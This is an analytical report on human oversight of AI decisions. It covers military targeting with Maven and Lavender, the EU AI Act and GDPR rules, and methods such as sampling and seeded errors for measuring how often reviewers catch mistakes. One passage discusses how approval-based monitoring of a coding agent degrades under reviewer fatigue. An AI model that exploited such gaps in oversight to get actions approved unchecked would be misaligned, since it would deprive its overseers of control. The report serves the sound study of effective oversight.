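| A planned strike is 24 to 48 hours away | Is the target still valid? |
| A request reaches the chain of command | Should the military attack it, and with what? |
| The strike is over | What did it hit? |

A target that passes one of these checks may still fail the next. For example, an analyst can confirm that a yellow box contains a truck and still not know whose truck it is.

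Maven's labels used to need a lot of correction. In 2024, according to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Today's models are probably much better, so analysts have fewer wrong labels to correct but also less reason to stay alert.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

In exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the Iraq war targeting cell that many consider the most efficient in US history. Probasco reports that the corps needed about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000.

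The comparison measures efficiency, and exercises with simulations and practice targets are a weak test of whether 20 people would notice a school. Those 20 may also depend on the thousands of people who gather the intelligence behind American target lists.

Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. According to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, one targeting officer estimated that they could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That would cut the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

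Software that collects data could let analysts decide faster and still think longer about each target. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Suppose a target took 100 minutes, including three minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could spend ten minutes thinking about each target, more than three times as long, and still get through ten times as many. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection by someone with a stake in the project, but the argument is sound. Its weakness is that an analyst who collects the data by hand also has a chance to notice problems with it, such as a photograph that is ten years old.

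### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

The war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers working in parallel would have longer for each. With 20 on duty at all times, each target could get nearly 29 minutes, and with 100, almost two and a half hours. Those times would halve if two people had to check every target independently. They would double if the reviewers had started a day earlier, which is plausible because many of the targets probably came from lists prepared before the war.

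The pace alone therefore doesn't show how thoroughly reviewers checked each target. They may have had an hour for each one, and may have used only a minute of it.

By the end of the first month, the total had reached 13,000 targets, O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). After the first day, the average was a little over 400 a day, less than half the first day's total. In July, according to unnamed sources, the American commander told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Analysts don't have years to prepare targets they find during a war, so the hastiest reviews may have taken place on days with fewer targets.

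Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. This is an informed judgment rather than a measurement. Measuring the depth of review would require the number of reviewers, the hours they worked, how long each file was open, the age of its newest image and the number of targets refused. As with permission prompts, the refusal rate would mean little by itself. An exercise with planted errors, such as a hospital recorded as a barracks, would directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

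The military would also have to record when it used AI. After an American strike in Iraq in February 2024, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, according to Egypt Independent.

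The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images examined by Amnesty International show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. An official told Egypt Independent's source that investigators had submitted the findings in April to Central Command, which directs US operations in the region. Stewart and Ali report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) that members of Congress demanded their release in July. Most public information about the cause therefore comes from unnamed sources.

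Most accounts of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, blame old intelligence. US officials told the New York Times that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint in the Oman Observer, when the agency's data is old, officers are expected to verify the target with newer images. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three unnamed sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to do this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's computer systems were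 not connected.

The accounts disagree about AI's role in the strike. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts and say that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators listed old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

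The officials running the inquiry examined whether any AI model was to blame, according to the New York Times. Press accounts conflict on what Claude does within Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, whereas The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

### Old intelligence or an unchecked recommendation

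Even a careful reviewer can miss an error when the intelligence is old. If the file describes a naval base and contains no recent image, someone who reads only the file will find nothing wrong with it. This can happen without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

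Automation bias is a different mistake, in which a person accepts an AI's output without checking it. It would have occurred if Maven recommended the site and a reviewer with access to newer images approved it because of that recommendation.

Software that ranks targets from an old database repeats the database's mistakes, and an old record may look more current on a live map than in a paper file. Both may have happened in Minab. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing military practice.

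The Pentagon could clear up much of this by disclosing whether the site was on the target list before Maven recommended it, what date the reviewers saw on the record, and whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

The reports also do not establish that reviewers ran out of time. If comparing old and new images takes half an hour per site, an assumed figure, a team of 25 analysts could check 1,000 sites in 500 hours of work, or two and a half working days. The 13,000 targets of the first month would take the same team more than six weeks, which is long but possible for a military that had compiled its lists over decades. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war, so they could have allowed time for checking beforehand.

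Software could have done part of this work. A program that compares satellite images might have flagged the new wall and the school's separate entrance, leaving people to examine only the sites that had changed. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. Palantir has since begun to emphasise civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

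### Lavender and the 20-second check

Nobody has published a review time for the American strikes, but there is an alleged one for Israel's. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and early in the war marked as many as 37,000 as suspects whom the air force might bomb. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

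The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The military's statement contradicts the officers' account of what Lavender does, but not necessarily their account of the review, since an officer could spend only 20 seconds on the required examination. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony, whereas the disputed figure of 1.2 seconds per insurance denial at Cigna came from company records.

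If the officers are right, what the check covered was a bigger problem than how short it was. They said the army had approved the system for wide use after a manual check of several hundred names found about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. Confirming that a target was male would catch any woman Lavender had marked, but it would miss every man marked by mistake, even if the officer spent an hour on it.

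## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for many civilian AI systems, but it does not cover military ones. Lawmakers postponed that duty in July 2026, and it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An older EU law on personal data already restricts decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement.

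### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The first is systems for sensitive purposes, including recruitment, education, access to essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and probably includes AI for breast-cancer screening.

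The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

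Article 14 then lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table are invented and concern a recruiter whose AI system ranks job applicants.

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Notice that it has begun to reject everyone from one university |
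| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a low rank may colour the reading of a good application |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability or a position in the ranking |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interview someone the system ranked last |
| Interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button | Halt the ranking in the middle of a hiring round |

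Lawmakers named automation bias but required only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. As in the flight-simulator experiments, awareness may help with only one kind of error. A recruiter who knows about the bias may question a strange rejection but still overlook a forged diploma that the system did not flag.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This doubles the checking work. If each check takes 72 seconds, verifying 400 matches takes 16 hours instead of eight. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate. These authorities are the most obvious users of such systems, so the exemption could cover many of the cases the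 rule was written for.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and alert the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Otherwise, it may organise its own staff and resources as it chooses to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

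### The new dates

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they cover it only after a significant change to its design. The same applies to new copies of the same model. A bank could buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and never have to meet Article 14 if the supplier sold the first copy in 2027 and has not significantly changed the design. Suppliers update AI systems often, so the exemption may not last long, but much depends on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even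 if their design has not changed.

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14 but weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any individual's level. People assigned to oversee high-risk systems will still need the competence that Article 26 requires. The Commission may also relax Article 14 for some regulated products if other EU safety rules protect people equally well.

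### When a decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

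Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so whether it applies depends on what the human reviewer does. It does not apply if an employee weighs the application and could decide differently. If the employee just clicks "confirm" on whatever the computer proposes, the decision is effectively automated and should be treated that way even if the employee signs it.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a similarly practical view in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A person refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding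 whether to sign a contract. Otherwise, the bank could not explain the score to the applicant because it does not know how the score works, and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

After this judgment, an organisation can't escape Article 22 merely because a person at another company formally makes the final decision. The court must look at how much that person relies on the score. But the judges set no threshold for "strongly". They also ruled on the agency's score, so they did not settle how much review a bank's own employee must do. *Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness, credits the SCHUFA judgment and an earlier one on airline passenger data with linking human intervention to fair decisions.

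Article 22 may change, because the Commission proposed a new version in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position for the wider package in October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the Parliament, and the existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree.

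### Do oversight rules protect people or the system?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict only decisions a machine makes alone, while others, such as Washington State's facial recognition law, require "meaningful human review".

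Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies expect. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms acceptable, because a government can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can also blame the reviewer, who is usually a junior employee.

Green would require agencies to justify in writing any algorithm for high-stakes decisions before using it, rather than drop human review and trust the algorithm. The agency would need evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. An agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, whoever reviews its output.

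The first flaw is real but varies a good deal with the task. The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, and The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after the algorithm was explained to them and they had worked with it for several rounds.

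Green's second objection applies more strongly to the GDPR than to the AI Act. Adding a person to a decision takes it outside Article 22's restriction, so a company has an obvious reason to add one as cheaply as possible. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must meet separate requirements, including ones on accuracy and data, whether or not anyone reviews its output, so a provider can't make up for a bad system by telling the customer to monitor it.

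There is also a good case for the duty itself. A provider that must enable oversight has to build a way to override the system and explain its output well enough for people to interpret it. Cigna's doctors saw billing codes but no medical records, according to former colleagues. A regulator could object to a design like that without proving that any particular doctor was careless.

The duty also means that someone has the authority to intervene, which can be useful even if that person misses most individual errors. A recruiter, for example, may still notice that the system has rejected every applicant over 50 and switch it off. Rejected applicants can also complain to someone who can change the result.

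This defence works only if the person improves on the system or can at least stop it. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated complex tasks and found that a person and a machine working together could produce the most value, but could also do worse than either alone when the person added more cost than performance. Article 14 requires the conditions for good oversight, but neither it nor Article 26 explicitly requires anyone to measure whether the oversight works.

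### Professionals and a biased adviser

The Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported the results in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, then, in a separate task, received a small loan and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used this data to train AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both traits.

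In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

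The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians each tended to favour their own nationality.

The Commission has described these results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that human oversight might even perpetuate discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in a conference abstract that people followed the AI in 55% of cases, which may explain the difference. If the AI preferred one applicant in each pair, people choosing at random would have agreed with it 50% of the time. The AI's overall influence may therefore have been weak,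 but people did not resist the biased advice any more than the fair advice.

Payment may also have mattered. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did well, and the generic models were more accurate on the training data (about 91% against 85%), which gave them some reason to accept those models' advice. The 13 participants in the follow-up interviews put the company's interests first when these conflicted with fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about trained overseers whose job is to find discrimination, but it does give reason for concern about ordinary staff who can override an AI and have targets to meet.

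### When volume exceeds capacity

These professionals had only 12 pairs to judge, so they were hardly overloaded. In *The Supervision Paradox* (March 2026), Hiroki Naito, a researcher at a Japanese instrument company, argues that oversight laws also have a problem with volume. Naito claims that human review becomes a formality once AI produces more than people can examine, because people have a biological limit and remain legally responsible.

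A later paper by Naito (2026) in *Flow-by-Flow* narrows the claim and expresses it as a formula. Reviewers can properly review everything only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each needs for a proper review, and C is the reviewers' available time. If the checking load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage each year while C grows by a fixed amount, the load must eventually exceed C.

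For example, an office might start with twice the reviewing time it needs. If the load grows 30% a year and the office hires nobody, the spare capacity runs out after about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Adding a tenth of the original staff every year extends this to about 3.9 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would extend it to about five years without any hiring, which is why Naito prefers limits on incoming work.

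The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether its conditions hold. Two of Naito's conditions are that errors can do severe harm and that no mechanical test can settle whether an item is correct. Many high-risk systems under the AI Act meet both. For instance, a program can't establish who would have been the best employee. It is more doubtful that the other conditions hold.

In the EU, responsibility stays with people or organisations, so a deployer that fails to oversee its software can't blame the software for that failure. But a company that is liable for errors might decide to pay compensation instead of hiring reviewers, so liability alone does not guarantee that anyone will try to review everything.

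Naito assumes that reviewing capacity grows slowly and by a fixed amount, but doesn't estimate this growth from data. Naito concedes in the second paper that training, tools and hiring can raise capacity. If capacity grows by the same percentage as the load, the load never catches up. A bank that earns money on each loan could pay for more reviewers as applications increase, whereas a court or a patent office may have to wait for its next budget. The companies in the Harvard study moved a lot of labour from writing code to reviewing it within a few years.

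**Anyone can submit more work.** Naito's examples are patents, lawsuits and scientific papers. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI. Outsiders write these documents with their own AI, whereas Article 14 covers the output of a high-risk system that the deployer uses. Recruitment can involve both, because applicants can use AI to send more applications and the employer's system then has to rank them all. In breast screening, outsiders can't add to the workload in this way because the programme decides how many women to invite. Naito explicitly excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff for this reason.

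**The excess persists, and reviewers respond by checking less.** Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions gave them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were weaker. But reviewers of AI-written code mostly let the queue grow. An institution can also refuse work or raise its fees. Review is more likely to become a formality where a deadline or quota rules out waiting.

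Naito argues that nominal review is not acceptable just because a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, because what matters is the total number of serious failures, which can rise even as accuracy improves. A system that makes 10,000 decisions with a 5% error rate produces 500 errors, while a more accurate one that makes 60,000 with a 1% error rate produces 600. This is a fair point about harm, but it leaves out the 50,000 additional decisions, some of which may have helped people who would otherwise have got no answer.

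The capacity argument therefore implies that deployers are most likely to fail at the EU's oversight duty if they can't control how much work arrives, add reviewers or let anyone wait. It does not show that the duty must fail.

### Could a reviewer oversee 400 decisions a day?

A large employer might use AI to recommend which job applicants to reject, and have each reviewer confirm or change 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, a reviewer would have an average of 72 seconds for each recommendation.

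Articles 14 and 26 don't forbid this. Like the American state insurance laws, they set no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. A regulator could argue that oversight at this pace isn't "effective", or that enough time is part of the "necessary support". No court can have tested either argument yet, because the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

The employer would still need evidence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy experts, warns that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has the training, authority or time to disagree with the system.

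Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on the check. In that time, a reviewer can confirm that an applicant lacks a compulsory nursing licence, but will struggle to assess ten years of varied experience. If a proper review takes five minutes, one person can do 96 a day, so reviewing 400 applications in a day takes just over four people.

The average could also result from a sensible division of labour. The reviewer might spend three hours on 360 clear cases, at 30 seconds each, and five hours on the 40 doubtful ones, at seven and a half minutes each. The employer would then have to show that most of the system's mistakes are among those 40.

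The employer could easily show that reviewers see the whole application, can overrule the AI without asking a manager and sometimes do. If the system's logs record when a reviewer opened and closed each file, they would also reveal any rejections confirmed in two seconds. The share of recommendations that reviewers change is less informative, as with permission prompts. The best evidence would be the catch rate, which the employer could measure with seeded errors. If 5% of the 400 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches a third of them, about 13 applicants a day still get the wrong result. The law does not specify whether that is acceptable.

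The GDPR is the more immediate problem for this employer because it already applies and protects each applicant individually. Someone whose application got 30 seconds of review can argue that the machine alone made the decision, and the careful review of 40 other people's applications won't help the employer. The employer would have to show that the reviewer really considered that application, or that one of the exceptions applies.

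The AI Act may become more precise before it takes effect. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, and technical standards are also in development. But it will be difficult to write a test for oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to a requirement such as "effective" oversight, which depends partly on whether people understand the system and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. An inspector can quickly check that a stop button works, but would have to watch people use the system to find out whether anyone would press it at the right time.

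## Ways to reduce the checking or make it work

If a reviewer faces 400 AI recommendations a day, the employer can send the reviewer fewer or automate part of the checking. The employer can also find out whether the existing checks catch errors. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it saves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selective review | People see only the cases where the AI is unsure | The AI is confident and wrong |
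| Sampling | The number of checks need not grow with the volume | A rare disaster falls outside the sample |
| Seeded errors | Nothing directly, but they show what the review is worth | The planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones |
| Interface changes | Sometimes a few minutes per item | People click through them, or do the whole job twice |
| Machine checks | A program repeats a check for almost nothing | The program checks something other than what people meant |
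| AI reviewers | AI does some of the reading | Several AI systems miss the same errors |

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

In selective review, an organisation accepts the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is high and sends the other cases to people. The Swedish mammography trial used a milder version in which a radiologist still read every low-scoring image.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the full version on fact-checking. They used statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of them true, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each one by estimating the probability that it was true. They then calibrated the scores, so that about 70% of the statements with a score of 70% were true. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements while seeing the scores. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that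 grew with their accuracy.

People got 73.5% of the statements right, about the same as the 73.3% they would have got right by copying the AI. But their accuracy depended heavily on the AI's score. When the score was 50%, favoring neither answer, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its score was 50%.

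The economists estimated that the reduced effort did little harm and that people lost more accuracy by trusting their own information too much. Twenty-nine percent of the statements people rated as definitely false were true. Moehring said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

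According to these results, the best policy was to accept the AI's answer when the score was below 33% or above 69% and let people decide the rest. In the second stage, new participants judged statements under this policy and several alternatives.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's score? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | Yes | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | No | 74.7% |
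| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |

Automation raised accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points but saved a lot of work. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that people judged only about a third of the statements under the policy in the second row.

Showing people the score on the doubtful cases added 0.2 points, which could be chance. In Moehring's radiology experiment, an uncertain score made radiologists less accurate than no score. An organisation might therefore do better to hide the score when it sends a doubtful case to a person.

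About one in five of the automated answers was still wrong, by the same rough calculation. The policy won because people did even worse on those statements, and because the experiment counted every error equally. A hospital would want much stricter limits. The participants were members of the public rather than professional fact-checkers, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

The calibration may be the hardest part to copy. The researchers used a large database of statements with known answers to work out what each score meant. An organisation without such records can't know whether "95% sure" means right 95% of the time. Even a well-calibrated system can become overconfident when a new kind of case arrives, and nobody would notice because nobody checks the confident cases.

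### Why sending everything to a person can backfire

Sending reviewers more cases can reduce the number of dangerous actions they stop. Suppose 1,000 proposed actions include 20 dangerous ones, and an AI filter ranks 18 of those among the 200 riskiest. A reviewer who reads only those 200 and catches 80% of the dangerous ones stops about 14. If the same reviewer has to read all 1,000 and the catch rate falls to 40%, they stop only eight. Reading everything is better only if the catch rate stays above 72%.

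*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation of a coding agent's approval requests. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes at first but became less reliable after a certain number of requests. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the system sent the reviewer 64% to 72% of all actions, depending on how soon fatigue set in. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so the percentages are weak evidence about real people. It is still plausible that real reviewers would stop more dangerous actions if they reviewed only some actions, because Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands much less often after 50 prompts.

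A shorter queue does not guarantee a better catch rate either, as Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant showed.

### What a clean sample proves

An organisation can estimate the error rate among the cases nobody reviews by checking a random sample of them. Suppose it checks n items and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

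(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If 300 randomly chosen items contain no errors, the error rate is probably below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error in more than 95% of such samples. Lijo's figure of 350 clean drafts for a rate of 0.85% comes from the same calculation. One error among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

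The sample can stay the same size as the volume grows. At 4 minutes each, checking 300 drafts takes the hypothetical office 20 hours, whether it sends out 10,000 answers or a million. But the office has to repeat the check when the supplier changes the AI or people start asking different questions. The comprehension audits proposed for AI companies rely on the same mathematics.

The rule holds only if the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only a share c of them, the chance of finding an error in any one item is c × p, and the upper bound becomes 3/(cn). At the office's catch rate of one third, finding no errors in 300 drafts shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%. An office should therefore check its sample much more carefully than it checks ordinary drafts, which is practical because the sample is small.

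Sampling can't protect against one rare catastrophe. Suppose the office sends out 100,000 answers a year, and one tells a person with a gas leak that there is no hurry. A random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including that answer. The sample will probably contain no errors, and the office can correctly conclude that its error rate is probably below 1%. But a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 wrong answers a year, and the sample wouldn't show how bad the worst of them is.

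To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 100,000 is this dangerous, the office would need to check about 300,000 answers, three years of its entire output, and find no dangerous ones. If it sampled letters it had already sent, it would also find a dangerous answer too late. A better defence is to have a person read every enquiry that mentions gas before the answer goes out, and to sample the rest. This works only for dangers that someone has anticipated.

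### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A random sample is also a poor way to measure reviewers' catch rate, because it contains so few errors. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates this with 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one lowers the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

Airport security screeners have the same problem in an extreme form. They decide within seconds whether each bag is harmless from its X-ray image, but they hardly ever see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, described in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Many countries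 require the system, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes for each decision. The screener can spot a threat or miss it, and can clear a harmless bag or stop it. The catch rate uses only the bags with threats, so a screener who stopped every bag would get the best possible score. An airport therefore also has to count how many harmless bags each screener stops.

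An office could do the same with letters. Suppose it plants 60 mistakes among its drafts over a few weeks and the staff catch 20. The estimated catch rate, c, is then 33%. The margin of error is roughly 2 × √(c(1 − c)/n), where n is the number of planted mistakes. Here that is about 12 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 21% and 46%. The office would need to plant 240 mistakes to halve the margin.

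The catch rate also lets an office estimate how many real errors its staff missed, which it can't do by counting only the errors they catch. If staff catch 17 real errors in a day and their catch rate is one third, there were about 51 errors and 34 of them went out. The range is wide if the catch rate could be anywhere between 21% and 46%, because the number that went out could then be anywhere from 20 to 64.

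All of this assumes that people find planted mistakes as hard to spot as real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, because the images contain visual flaws or show implausible situations. A screener may learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. An office could reduce this problem by planting errors its AI made in the past, but somebody noticed those errors, and the ones everybody has missed are probably harder to spot.

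Planted errors also make mistakes more common, which may keep reviewers more alert, as extra targets did in experiments by Becker and colleagues. Reviewers might then catch a smaller share of mistakes once the planting stops.

Finally, a planted error must not cause harm. The bomb in an X-ray image exists only on the screen, but a hospital that plants a wrong dose in a draft message needs software that blocks it if the doctor presses "send".

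### Changing what the reviewer sees

Some interfaces make people decide before they see the AI's answer. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system to make people think before they accept a suggestion. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI. People rated the cognitive forcing interfaces less favourably than ones that took less effort, so staff may resist using them.

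Deciding before seeing the AI's answer protects the reviewer's own judgment, but it takes work. It adds little work if the decision takes seconds, as it often does with an X-ray or mammogram. A clerk who wrote a full answer before opening the AI's draft would save no work, but could instead spend half a minute noting what a good answer must contain. For example, a doctor who had written "ask about pregnancy" before opening the AI's draft about nausea would be less likely to send advice about diet without asking.

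Another option is to collect people's judgments and let a formula combine them with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7% of people's wrong answers came from poorly combining their own judgments with the AI's. But even the best formula would have done no better in fact-checking than letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about.

Many products require people to approve each stage. Islam and colleagues built a tool that drafts literature reviews and can't continue until the user approves the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 35% of the 63 participants reported high trust in the AI's summaries without further human checking. Those who expected to save more time tended to trust the summaries more, although the link was weak. The study did not measure whether anyone checked properly, and most participants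 were students or researchers in software engineering. Still, requiring people to approve something may not ensure that they read it.

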